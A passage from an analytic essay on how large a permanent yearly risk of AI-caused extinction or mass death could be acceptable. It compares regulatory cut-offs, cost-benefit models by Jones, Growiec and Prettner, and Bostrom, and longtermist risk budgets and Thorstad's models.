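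RHIC went ahead, and *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that a search there found no strangelet candidates. No court has ruled on the limit. Opponents sued to stop CERN's Large Hadron Collider, but a federal court in Hawaii dismissed their case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, argues that the usual way of deciding whether to grant an injunction starts to break down when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. He expected judges to face more such cases and listed artificially intelligent machines among the possible causes.

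### The asteroid test

Some policymakers at Brookhaven and CERN considered a simpler rule, that a new risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks humanity already runs. Kent calls this the argument of dominant risk. The largest natural risk that anyone can estimate well is a huge asteroid strike, which Hellman used as a yardstick for nuclear war and which has a chance of about 1 in 100 million a year. Such an impact might not kill everyone, so Kent puts the yearly risk of extinction from asteroids at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. The *asteroid test* allows an artificial risk below about 1 in a billion a year or, in a stricter version, only one that is very small compared with that.

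The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero, a former head of the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, preferred the stricter version. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001), he thought that an artificial risk ten thousand times smaller than the asteroid risk should be small enough, and said he would probably support a worthwhile project whose yearly risk of ultimate catastrophe was reliably below 1 in a trillion. For 8 billion people that is 0.008 expected deaths a year, close to the 0.01 allowed by the extended British F-N line, which was derived by an unrelated method. The plain asteroid test allows eight expected deaths a year, a thousand times Calogero's limit.

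A benchmark based on all natural dangers together would be harder to estimate. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how high the natural rate could be from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they consider a higher rate almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance would be one in ten, so they consider higher rates unlikely. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which has existed for about two million years, lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

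Estimates based on human survival may understate the risk of extinction, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If that ability can arise by chance at any time, correcting for the bias raises the highest plausible extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if the ability takes a nearly fixed time to develop, close to the full 200,000 years, which they find implausible.

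These figures are upper bounds on natural risk, so using them as the benchmark for AI would be a mistake. A rule that allowed any risk below 1 in 870,000 a year would permit about 9,200 expected deaths a year, over a thousand times more than the asteroid test, only because the fossil record can't rule out a higher natural rate. Such a rule would let people add more risk the less they knew about natural dangers.

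The test is even looser for the smaller reference event. The fourteenth-century Black Death may have killed more than one person in ten worldwide. If nature produced such a disaster once every thousand years, a regime could pass the test with nearly a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of killing 800 million people. Dividing that limit by Calogero's factor of ten thousand would still allow a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, or 80 expected deaths a year. A regime that used the test for both events would have to limit the risk of extinction very strictly but could accept a fairly high risk of losing a tenth of humanity.

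Kent reports that many thoughtful people find the argument of dominant risk reasonable and that many equally thoughtful people find it irrational, as he does. He points out that everyone alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for arguing that natural deaths far outnumber the ones it caused. The natural risk from asteroids could also fall, which would make the test stricter. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, and people may learn to deflect large ones.

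In the test's favour, an added risk far below the natural one barely changes humanity's prospects, but only if few people add such risks. Calogero warned that humanity would be unlikely to last many more centuries if everyone claimed the right to impose a tiny risk of global catastrophe. If each of 8 billion people imposed a separate 1-in-a-trillion risk every year, the total would be 0.8% a year, and civilization would have less than an even chance of lasting a century.

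### Whether any risk is small enough to ignore

A limit of zero is unworkable. Calogero remarked that every act, even a breath, has some nonzero probability of ending the world. People who accept that usually look for a cut-off, often called a *de minimis* level, below which a risk doesn't count. The best-known cut-off is one in a million.

That figure comes largely from American cancer regulation. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, it became harder to say what "none" meant. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute suggested treating a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million as "virtual safety". The Food and Drug Administration proposed that figure in 1973 for traces of animal drugs in meat, then settled on 1 in a million in 1977. Other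 agencies adopted the new figure, though not uniformly. American air pollution rules aim for 1 in a million for as many people as possible but allow about 1 in 10,000 for the person most exposed, and international guidelines on impurities in medicines generally use 1 in 100,000.

None of these agencies derived its number from a theory of what people ought to accept, and none was considering a risk that everyone shares. The American agencies also meant the risk over a lifetime. One in a million over 70 years is about 1 in 70 million a year. HSE's "broadly acceptable" level is 1 in a million a year, which is 70 times looser. Applied to extinction, the American limit would allow about 114 expected deaths a year and the British limit 8,000.

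Courts have sometimes refused to allow a cut-off below which a risk can be ignored. In 1987 a federal appeals court considered a dye, Orange No. 17, whose lifetime cancer risk the Food and Drug Administration put at no more than 1 in 19 billion. The agency wanted to approve it as harmless for practical purposes. The judges held that the law Congress had passed did not allow this, however small the risk.

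Philosophers object more generally that whether a risk falls below a cut-off depends on how someone divides it up. Suppose regulators ignore any risk under 1 in a million a year, and an AI regime carries a yearly extinction risk of 0.9 in a million. They can ignore it each year, but the risk over two years is 1.8 in a million, which is above the cut-off. Over a million years, the chance of extinction is about 59%. Dividing a risk by cause has the same effect, since the risk from each of ten companies can be below the cut-off when their combined risk is above it.

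The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one of the earliest cut-offs below which a risk could be ignored. He noticed that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next 24 hours, a risk of about 1 in 10,000, and concluded that people could treat any probability that small as zero. But a man who faced that risk every day would have about a 3.6% chance of dying within the year. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), listed ignoring small chances among the common mistakes in moral mathematics. He thought a tiny chance can matter a great deal when very many people are exposed to it or when people take it very many times, and both would be true of a permanently accepted risk of AI catastrophe.

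The obvious fix is to apply the cut-off to the total risk from all causes over all time. No constant yearly risk above zero would then pass if the regime had no end. If the regime could last only as long as the habitable Earth, a cut-off of 1 in a million for the whole billion years would allow 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, the same as Kent's figure for people now alive. But anyone applying such a cut-off would need to know every other risk that counts towards the total. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson's central argument in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) is that a cut-off either requires people to ignore things they plainly shouldn't, such as the certain death of one person when the risk is spread thinly over a large population, or is impossible for people with ordinary knowledge to use.

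Kent did not expect agreement on any cut-off for global catastrophe, even one as low as 1 in 10²⁰. But regulators have limited staff and can't work on reducing every risk. An inspector can reasonably leave a 1-in-10¹⁵ risk alone, without pretending it is zero, if her time would prevent more deaths elsewhere.

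## Weighing the risk against the benefits

An inspector who leaves a tiny risk alone because she can save more lives elsewhere is weighing costs against benefits. Many economists would treat much larger risks the same way. They would judge the risk from AI by what people get in return for it and what they would have to give up to reduce it further, rather than by a fixed limit.

### Gross disproportion

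British safety law already works partly in this way, through ALARP. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, operators had to list further measures that could reduce the risk and explain why they had not taken them. They had to adopt every reasonable measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance assumed that most operators could find something more to do without closing the plant.

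Inspectors can express disproportion as a ratio, the cost of a measure divided by the money value of the harm it prevents. In 2008 HSE valued one avoided death at about £1.65 million. If the limit on the ratio were 1, an operator would have to spend up to that amount for each expected death avoided, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE treated 1 as the minimum limit for tolerable risks and wanted the limit to rise with the danger. It mentioned a suggested maximum of 10 but said that nobody had settled how the limit should rise. Inspectors could also raise the limit for sites near hospitals or large numbers of children, because evacuation would be difficult. Nobody can evacuate from a global catastrophe, so an AI regime would have a strong case for using the maximum.

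Suppose a safety measure would cut the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in a million. It would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth £13.2 billion at HSE's 2008 figure. With a limit of 10, the regime would have to adopt the measure unless it cost more than 10 times the benefit, or £132 billion a year. If the measure instead cut the risk of the catastrophe that kills 800 million people by the same amount, the regime would have to pay up to £13.2 billion a year.

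Under ALARP, the point at which an AI regime could stop spending more on safety depends on what safety costs. Suppose each halving of the extinction risk adds £100 billion a year to the cost. With a limit of 1, the regime could stop when the risk reached about 1 in 66,000 a year, and with a limit of 10, at about 1 in 660,000. If AI made safety research ten times cheaper, both risks would be ten times lower. If safety were very expensive, the regime could meet its duty while running a fairly high risk forever. At 1 in 66,000 a year, the chance of extinction over ten thousand years is about 14%.

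### What a lasting risk costs each person

The £1.65 million is a value of a statistical life, or VSL, which economists work out from what people pay for small cuts in their own risk. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they pay $10 million between them for one expected life. American agencies use roughly that value. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), compares it with average American consumption of about $56,000 a year, which makes a life worth about 180 years of consumption. Rounding this to 200 gives a simple formula for the cost of a yearly extinction risk *h* to each person:

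share of consumption = 200 × *h*

An extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about as bad for each person as losing 2% of their consumption every year, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 is about as bad as losing 20%. For a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, the equivalent losses are 0.2% and 2%. An AI regime that made everyone permanently more than 2% richer would make up for an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

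The formula breaks down when the risk is large. At 1 in 200 a year, it implies that people would give up everything they consume to eliminate the risk. Jones runs into the same problem with a one-time risk of 1%. At the standard VSL, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than American GDP per person. The VSL comes from small payments. As people give up more, each remaining dollar matters more to them, so they would pay less than the formula predicts to escape a large risk. They would also need more than it predicts to accept one, because each extra dollar matters less as they receive more.

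Economists describe how fast the value of extra money falls as a person gets richer with a number called the *curvature* of utility, or relative risk aversion. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit.

Suppose people receive *x* times today's consumption every year in exchange for accepting a yearly catastrophe risk of *h*. Ignoring ordinary growth, they break even when the yearly gain in wellbeing, measured in years of today's consumption, equals 200*h*. That gain is ln *x* with a curvature of 1, 1 − 1/*x* with a curvature of 2, and (1 − 1/*x*²)/2 with a curvature of 3. The table shows how much richer people would have to be to break even.

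| Yearly risk of extinction | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 25% | 29% |
| 1 in 400 | 65% | 100% | no amount is enough |
| 1 in 200 | 172% | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

Curvature hardly matters at 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in 200 it decides whether any deal is possible.

Better medicine can also offset the risk, and it doesn't lose value in the same way. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.8% of humanity each year. At that rate, other deaths would have to fall by 1.25% to offset an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. However, most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would also kill the young. If a typical patient gained ten years and a typical victim of extinction lost forty, AI would have to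 cut other deaths by about 5% instead.

### Growth against extinction

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones considers whether faster growth could justify a risk of extinction. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone in any year that people use it. He estimates that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption to an average American. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is equivalent to 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep using it. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and they should never start.

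Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so even at a yearly risk of 1% they should eventually stop using AI. With a utility curvature of 1, Jones finds they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. He says he made up the 1% and 2%.

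This model allows too much risk for a regime that must manage AI indefinitely, because it assumes that each year's risk brings a permanent gain in income and that the danger ends when people stop using AI. But it implies that the acceptable risk should fall over time. With a curvature of 2, people ten times as rich as Americans are now would value a year of life at 69 times a year's consumption, so they should accept a risk of only about 1 in 700 for another year of 10% growth.

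The second model treats extinction as a single gamble. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, ordinary mortality is 1% a year, and the planner discounts the future by another 1% a year. Jones finds that people should accept a risk of up to 35% with a curvature close to 1, 4.9% with a curvature of 2, and 1.9% with a curvature of 3. Making everyone infinitely rich at once would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%. Halving ordinary mortality would raise them to 29% and 26.5%, even with growth of 10%, because medical gains are, in his phrase, "in the same units" as extinction risk.

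Jones's assumptions imply a limit for a danger that returns every year forever, though he doesn't calculate it. Without medical gains, the break-even risk is about 1 in 140 a year with curvature close to 1, 1 in 1,000 with curvature of 2, and 1 in 2,600 with curvature of 3. Halving mortality removes an ordinary risk of death of 0.5% a year, so people could accept that much more extinction risk, and the limits loosen to about 1 in 80, 1 in 170 and 1 in 190.

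#### A risk that rises to a ceiling

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a lasting risk directly. It considers AI systems that take over the economy's main decisions and raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. A planner who maximizes total welfare, discounts the future by 3% a year and has a utility curvature of 1.5 would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 0.28% to build them. In the bounded-risk case, where the yearly danger grows with consumption but never passes a fixed ceiling, the same planner would accept a ceiling of about 1 in 11,000 a year. The acceptable ceiling is 1.65% a year with a curvature of 1, and 1 in 2.8 million with a curvature of 2. If the danger instead rises without limit, even slowly, the planner with a curvature of 1.5 would essentially never build such systems.

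These limits are much stricter than those implied by Jones's assumptions, mainly because the two papers value life differently. Jones sets the value of a year of life to match American policy. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a subsistence minimum, and their published cut-offs fit a starting level about 47,000 times that minimum. With a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. Few people would give up that much for one more year of life. If the value were six, the same discount rate, curvature and growth would allow a constant risk of about 1 in 185 a year. The strict limits therefore reflect where Growiec and Prettner placed the subsistence minimum more than how cautious people are.

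#### The discount rate

With a curvature of 1.5, the highest acceptable yearly risk in the bounded-risk case is about 1 in 6,700 if the planner discounts the future by 5% a year, and 1 in 625,000 if the rate is 0.2%. Growiec and Prettner also find that a planner with a 3% rate would accept certain extinction, provided it came at least 196 years after the AI takeover. That result is not reassuring, and it arises because, at 3%, a loss 196 years away counts for about a 360th of the same loss today.

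Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones does this in the case of infinite wealth, with a curvature of 2, the acceptable one-off risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would enjoy the longer lives. Someone who cares about the distant future can therefore favour either caution or risk, depending on how much they expect AI to improve medicine and whether people could get the same improvements without the risk.

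### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now if nobody spends anything on safety. In his model, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

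The result varies widely with the assumptions. Across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them it is zero. It is also zero if the risk over the decade is 0.1%, or about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the other assumptions are unchanged, because the first dollar then buys about 30 cents' worth of safety. An ordinary cost-benefit analyst would reject that spending, but an inspector who applied ALARP with a limit of 10 would require it.

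None of these results depends on caring about people who are not yet born. Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also argue, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending without giving any weight to future generations. In a US population of about 340 million, for example, removing an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would save an expected 34,000 lives annually, worth $340 billion at $10 million each. This argument is useful because governments already apply the method to roads and air pollution, so they would not have to adopt a new moral theory. But a US government that counted only its own citizens would ignore about 96% of the deaths, and each country would have an incentive to leave the spending to others.

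### Risky surgery

Bostrom gives the most permissive argument. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* then lengthens the average life if

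(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%. Discounting later years by 3% a year lowers the 97% to about 44%.

Waiting for safer AI also means that people die whom AI might have saved. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* estimates that if the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months without discounting and 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn most once they can study a system that is ready to launch, so he favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it.

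Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom had already said that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, since it leaves out future generations and much else. That is a fair defence, but it means nobody can use the 97% as an acceptable level of risk.

Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe comes only once, when superintelligence is launched. If superintelligence instead brought a lasting risk, the average person alive today would still live longer as long as the yearly risk was below 1/40 − 1/1,400, or about 2.4%. At that rate, people alive today would on average live as long as they would without superintelligence, but humanity would have about a 9% chance of surviving a century.

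Medical success would also make a lasting risk much harder to accept. An extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year shortens expected life by about two months for someone with 40 years left, but by about 170 years for someone with 1,400 years left. If people accepted the risk in exchange for better medicine and the medicine worked, extinction risk would then account for about 12% of each person's chance of dying. They would have good reason to demand a lower limit, so the original limit shouldn't be permanent, even if it was fair when it was set.

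The table lists the permanent yearly risks at which the benefits to people would just offset the risk. These are ten times as high for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people as for one that kills everyone, and the same ratio holds under any limit on individual risk.

| Assumptions | Break-even *h*, extinction | Break-even *h*, 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption 2% higher for good | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
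| Other deaths 1.25% lower | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Jones, curvature 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Jones, curvature 2, mortality halved | 1 in 170 | 1 in 17 |
| Growiec and Prettner, curvature 1.5 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Growiec and Prettner, curvature 2 | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 280,000 |
| Bostrom, life expectancy only | 1 in 41 | 1 in 4 |

These are the highest risks worth accepting if the only alternative is giving up the benefits. ALARP could still require a regime to reduce the risk further.

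### Who gains and who pays

Hansson's test is whether the people who bear a risk share in its benefits. Cost-benefit analysts usually ask only whether the winners from a policy *could* compensate the losers, not whether they will. By Jones's reasoning, poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra income is worth more to them. With a curvature of 2, someone who lives on half of average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their yearly consumption, compared with six times for someone with average consumption. Bostrom similarly thinks people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch. Both arguments assume these people would receive the income or the medicine.

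A regime could make sure that everyone is compensated for the risk by paying them a yearly dividend. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the dividend would have to be about 2% of each person's consumption, which an economy growing at 10% a year could easily afford.

Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would pass his simplest test, because the remaining 4% would live long enough to raise average life expectancy. His later models give more weight to short lives and to people who are badly off, but they still weigh one person's death against another's extra years. HSE's approach would rule out such a launch because it first sets a limit on individual risk and weighs costs and benefits only below that limit.

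Another objection is that nobody can pay compensation after extinction. After a chemical accident, courts can make the company pay the victims' families, which gives companies a reason to be careful. A company that might destroy the world lacks this incentive, because no courts or claimants would be left. The reply is that the VSL measures what people would accept in advance, so they can be compensated through higher income before anything goes wrong. This works only if someone collects the money from developers every year. One way to collect it would be a tax on AI chips, which Jones raises as a possible way to fund safety research.

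It is also doubtful that the VSL measures the right loss. It comes from people's choices about dangers that would leave their families and society alive. Jones concedes that his models treat the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people would object. Growiec and Prettner give a biological reason to distinguish the two. People can insure against their own deaths by having children, but humanity has no such insurance, so individuals may be more willing to risk death than a species should be to risk extinction. If dying in an extinction is ten times worse than dying alone, as a parent might think, the formula becomes 2,000 × *h*, and a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 costs 20% of consumption.

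Most of these calculations also leave out people who are not yet born. When Jones adds the welfare of one future generation the size of the present population, the best level of safety spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Defenders of counting only living people can reply that those people's interests already justify far more spending than governments now make. That is a good reason to spend more, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much is enough. A permanent yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, which Jones's assumptions allow with a curvature of 2, would almost certainly lead to extinction within ten thousand years.

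## The longtermist case against any lasting risk

Jones adds one future generation to his calculation, but longtermists count every generation that could follow. In the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad define longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority today. Many longtermists conclude that people should never settle for a steady yearly risk of extinction, even one that looks small.

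### The argument

Their argument has three premises:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive now.
2. Extinction would forfeit all of it.
3. A yearly risk that never falls makes extinction practically certain in the end.

If all three are true, a regime that holds the risk steady only delays the loss.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives the best-known estimate of how large the future could be. He supposes that 10 billion people could live around an average star. The cluster of galaxies that includes ours has about 10¹³ stars, so it could then hold 10²³ people at once, and every second of delay in settling it would prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives. Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives is far smaller because it assumes that nobody ever leaves the Earth, but it is still millions of times the present population.

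Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Non-utilitarians can accept the argument too, as long as they give each person's welfare full weight no matter how many other people exist or when that person lives.

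Derek Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of humanity, although it would kill only slightly more people. Longtermists therefore see the two reference events very differently. The death of 800 million people would be terrible, but it would destroy humanity's long-term future only if the survivors never recovered.

The third premise fails if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough, so the argument leaves room for a regime with no end date.

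### Existential security and the risk budget

Ord's account of existential security allows for such a regime. In *The Precipice*, he says that humanity has to get out of immediate danger and also build lasting safeguards that make later failure almost impossible. He wants "a strict risk budget over our entire future" rather than zero risk, which he considers impossible and thinks people could do harm by pursuing. He describes risk as a non-renewable resource that must be rationed over the generations. At a seminar reported by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he called the present level of risk "unsustainable" and said that people will either destroy themselves or build institutions to manage it. He suggested that the world start by committing 1% of its GDP.

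To turn the budget into a yearly limit, suppose people allow a 1% risk of extinction over the next billion years, about as long as Kent expected the Earth to stay habitable. Spread evenly, the budget gives

0.01 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion a year

For 8 billion people, that risk amounts to 0.08 expected deaths a year. The extended British F-N line allows 0.01, and Kent's test of one expected death in ten years allows 0.1. The closeness of the three figures is partly a coincidence, because a risk budget spread over a million years would allow a thousand times more risk each year.

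A regime could also use up most of its risk budget early. If the yearly risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls by 1% every year, the total over all time is 0.0001 ÷ 0.01, which is again 1%. The risk would be about 1 in 27,000 after a century and 1 in 230 million after a thousand years. The first generation could live at the British ceiling for individual risk, but the total would stay at 1% only if every later generation kept cutting the risk. People now alive would have the loosest limits and could not make their descendants keep to the tighter ones.

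The catastrophe that kills 800 million people counts against the budget only because the survivors might never recover. The chance that they never do is 1 − *Q* in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, and the table assumes it is 1 in 100. The table also applies the whole 1% budget to each event separately.

| How the regime uses a 1% budget | Allowed *h*, extinction | Allowed *h*, 800 million deaths |
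|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 10,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Evenly over a million years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| Evenly over a billion years | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a billion |
| Falling by 1% a year forever | 1 in 10,000 in the first year | 1 in 100 in the first year |

A 1-in-100 yearly chance of losing 800 million people means 8 million expected deaths a year, which few people would call tolerable. A longtermist risk budget therefore can't replace limits on deaths, and for a catastrophe of this size those limits will usually be stricter.

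Longtermism doesn't determine the 1% budget either. Someone who only wants to maximize the expected number of good lives would prefer a budget of 0.1% to 1%, and 0.01% to 0.1%, unless reaching the lower figure meant giving up too much.

### Thorstad's model

The philosopher David Thorstad has worked out how much the future is worth if the risk never goes away. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life has the same value *v*, each century carries the same chance *r* of extinction, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

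*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk stays at 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if it stays at 0.1%.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The gain is just *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century. Removing this century's risk entirely would save humanity with probability *r*, and the future it saved, including the current century, would be worth *v*/*r*. The expected gain is therefore *v*, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%. Similarly, a regime that removed all risk for five centuries and then collapsed would be worth five centuries. The model supports the longtermist claim that holding off a danger for a while only gains time.

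If people instead cut the risk by the same fraction in every century, the gain is

*f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*

If the risk falls permanently from 1% to 0.1% a century, *f* is 0.9, so the gain is 9 × 100*v*, or the value of 900 centuries. Another tenfold cut, to 0.01%, would add the value of 9,000 more.

Thorstad uses the model against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. People who make this claim often also believe that the risk is very high. Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, argues that high risk weakens the claim, because if risk is high in every century, the future being saved is probably short. If the risk is 20% a century, even cutting it to 18% in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

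Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could lower the risk millions of years from now, which is a fair objection to anyone who claims that a donation or a new law would do so. But choosing a permanent level of risk means choosing *r* for every century, and the formula makes that choice enormously important. His doubt then applies to whether the limit would last, since nobody alive now can guarantee what it will mean in the year 5000.

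How long a reduction in risk lasts matters as much as its size. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán rebuilds the model in yearly steps and varies how long reductions last, which he calls their *persistence*. One of his examples is a law restricting computing power for AI that a new government overturns after five years. In another case, the yearly risk is 0.2229%, or about 20% a century, for the next hundred years and 0.01% after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years would be worth about 29 years of life at today's level. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% forever, the same reduction would be worth only about two and a half years.

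The model also implies that large sacrifices would be justified. If people could permanently halve the risk by giving up a share of everything good in every century, the trade would be worthwhile as long as the share was less than half. This is true at any starting level, from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in a billion, so it would never be reasonable for the regime to stop reducing the risk. The result does not hold if the future is finite. At 1 in 100 billion a year over a billion years, the expected loss is about half a percent of the future, and halving the risk would be worth giving up only about a quarter of a percent of wellbeing each year.

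### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists can answer Thorstad by rejecting his assumption that the risk is constant. Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that civilizations enter when they invent powerful technology and that some survive. If risk falls steeply once humanity gets through this period, each year of survival now could lead to a very long future.

*High risk, low reward* adds to the model the possibility that a perilous period is followed by much lower risk. If the risk is 20% a century during the period and 0.01% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, 27 if it lasts ten, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. The last figure is so small because humanity would almost surely die out before reaching safety, whatever people did now.

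Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting such a fall and finds all of them too weak:

- **Wisdom.** Ord hopes that humanity will become more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad replies that the largest countries already contain more than 15% of the world's population, and several others at least 5%. Uniting such countries under one government would make it care about at most twenty times as many people, while the required fall in risk is far greater than twentyfold.
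- **Wealth.** In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies value extra consumption less and spend more on safety, so risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that technology drives the main risks more than consumption does. The result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, whereas each country would rather leave the cost to others.
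- **Space.** Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids. But Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth could probably reach Mars.

In a footnote, Thorstad excludes the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, for example by putting civilization under one controlling system that manages every other risk. That is understandable in a short paper, but this possibility matters most for an AI regime. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that a benign superintelligence might permanently neutralize other existential risks, and gives a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, its author called the figure a subjective judgement.

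Other critics say that even a much smaller chance would be enough. The 2022 paper concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false", and the later version calls the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. For example, a 1% chance of reaching a safe period worth 10,000 centuries has an expected value of 100 centuries. If the regime runs a 1% risk of extinction before humanity reaches that period, the expected loss of that value alone is one century.

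Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". He points out that the hopeful story, the time of perils, combines several strong claims: risk must be very high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. He sees no reason to give this combination a probability of 1%, or even 1 in 100,000. He adds that anyone can invent rival stories with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator tortures everyone for ages, so people need evidence before they give any of them weight. In a comment on the post, Chappell objected that such stories are nowhere near as credible as the time of perils, and that he had only been explaining how expected value works.

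Chappell is right that an inconclusive case can still support a probability high enough to matter. It would be odd to be more than 99.99% sure that no technology or institution will ever make humanity safe. But Thorstad's demand for evidence matters more when someone wants to rely on the danger passing. A regime that accepts a high risk now because it expects the risk to fall soon is relying on a drop that nobody has shown to be likely. If the risk doesn't fall within the planned period, the regime will exceed its budget. A 1% budget allows a risk of about 1 in 3,000 a year for thirty years, but after three centuries at that rate the total risk is close to 10%.

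### Other dangers and a smaller future

Even if an AI regime met a very strict limit, other dangers could end humanity. A *Summary* of another paper by Thorstad explains that leaving out this background risk can make reducing one danger look much more valuable than it is. In the yearly version of the model, if AI adds a risk *h* and everything else adds *b*, the future is worth about 1/(*h* + *b*) years. If *b* is 1 in 10,000, cutting the AI risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million almost doubles the value of the future. Cutting it further, to 1 in 100 billion, adds only 1%.

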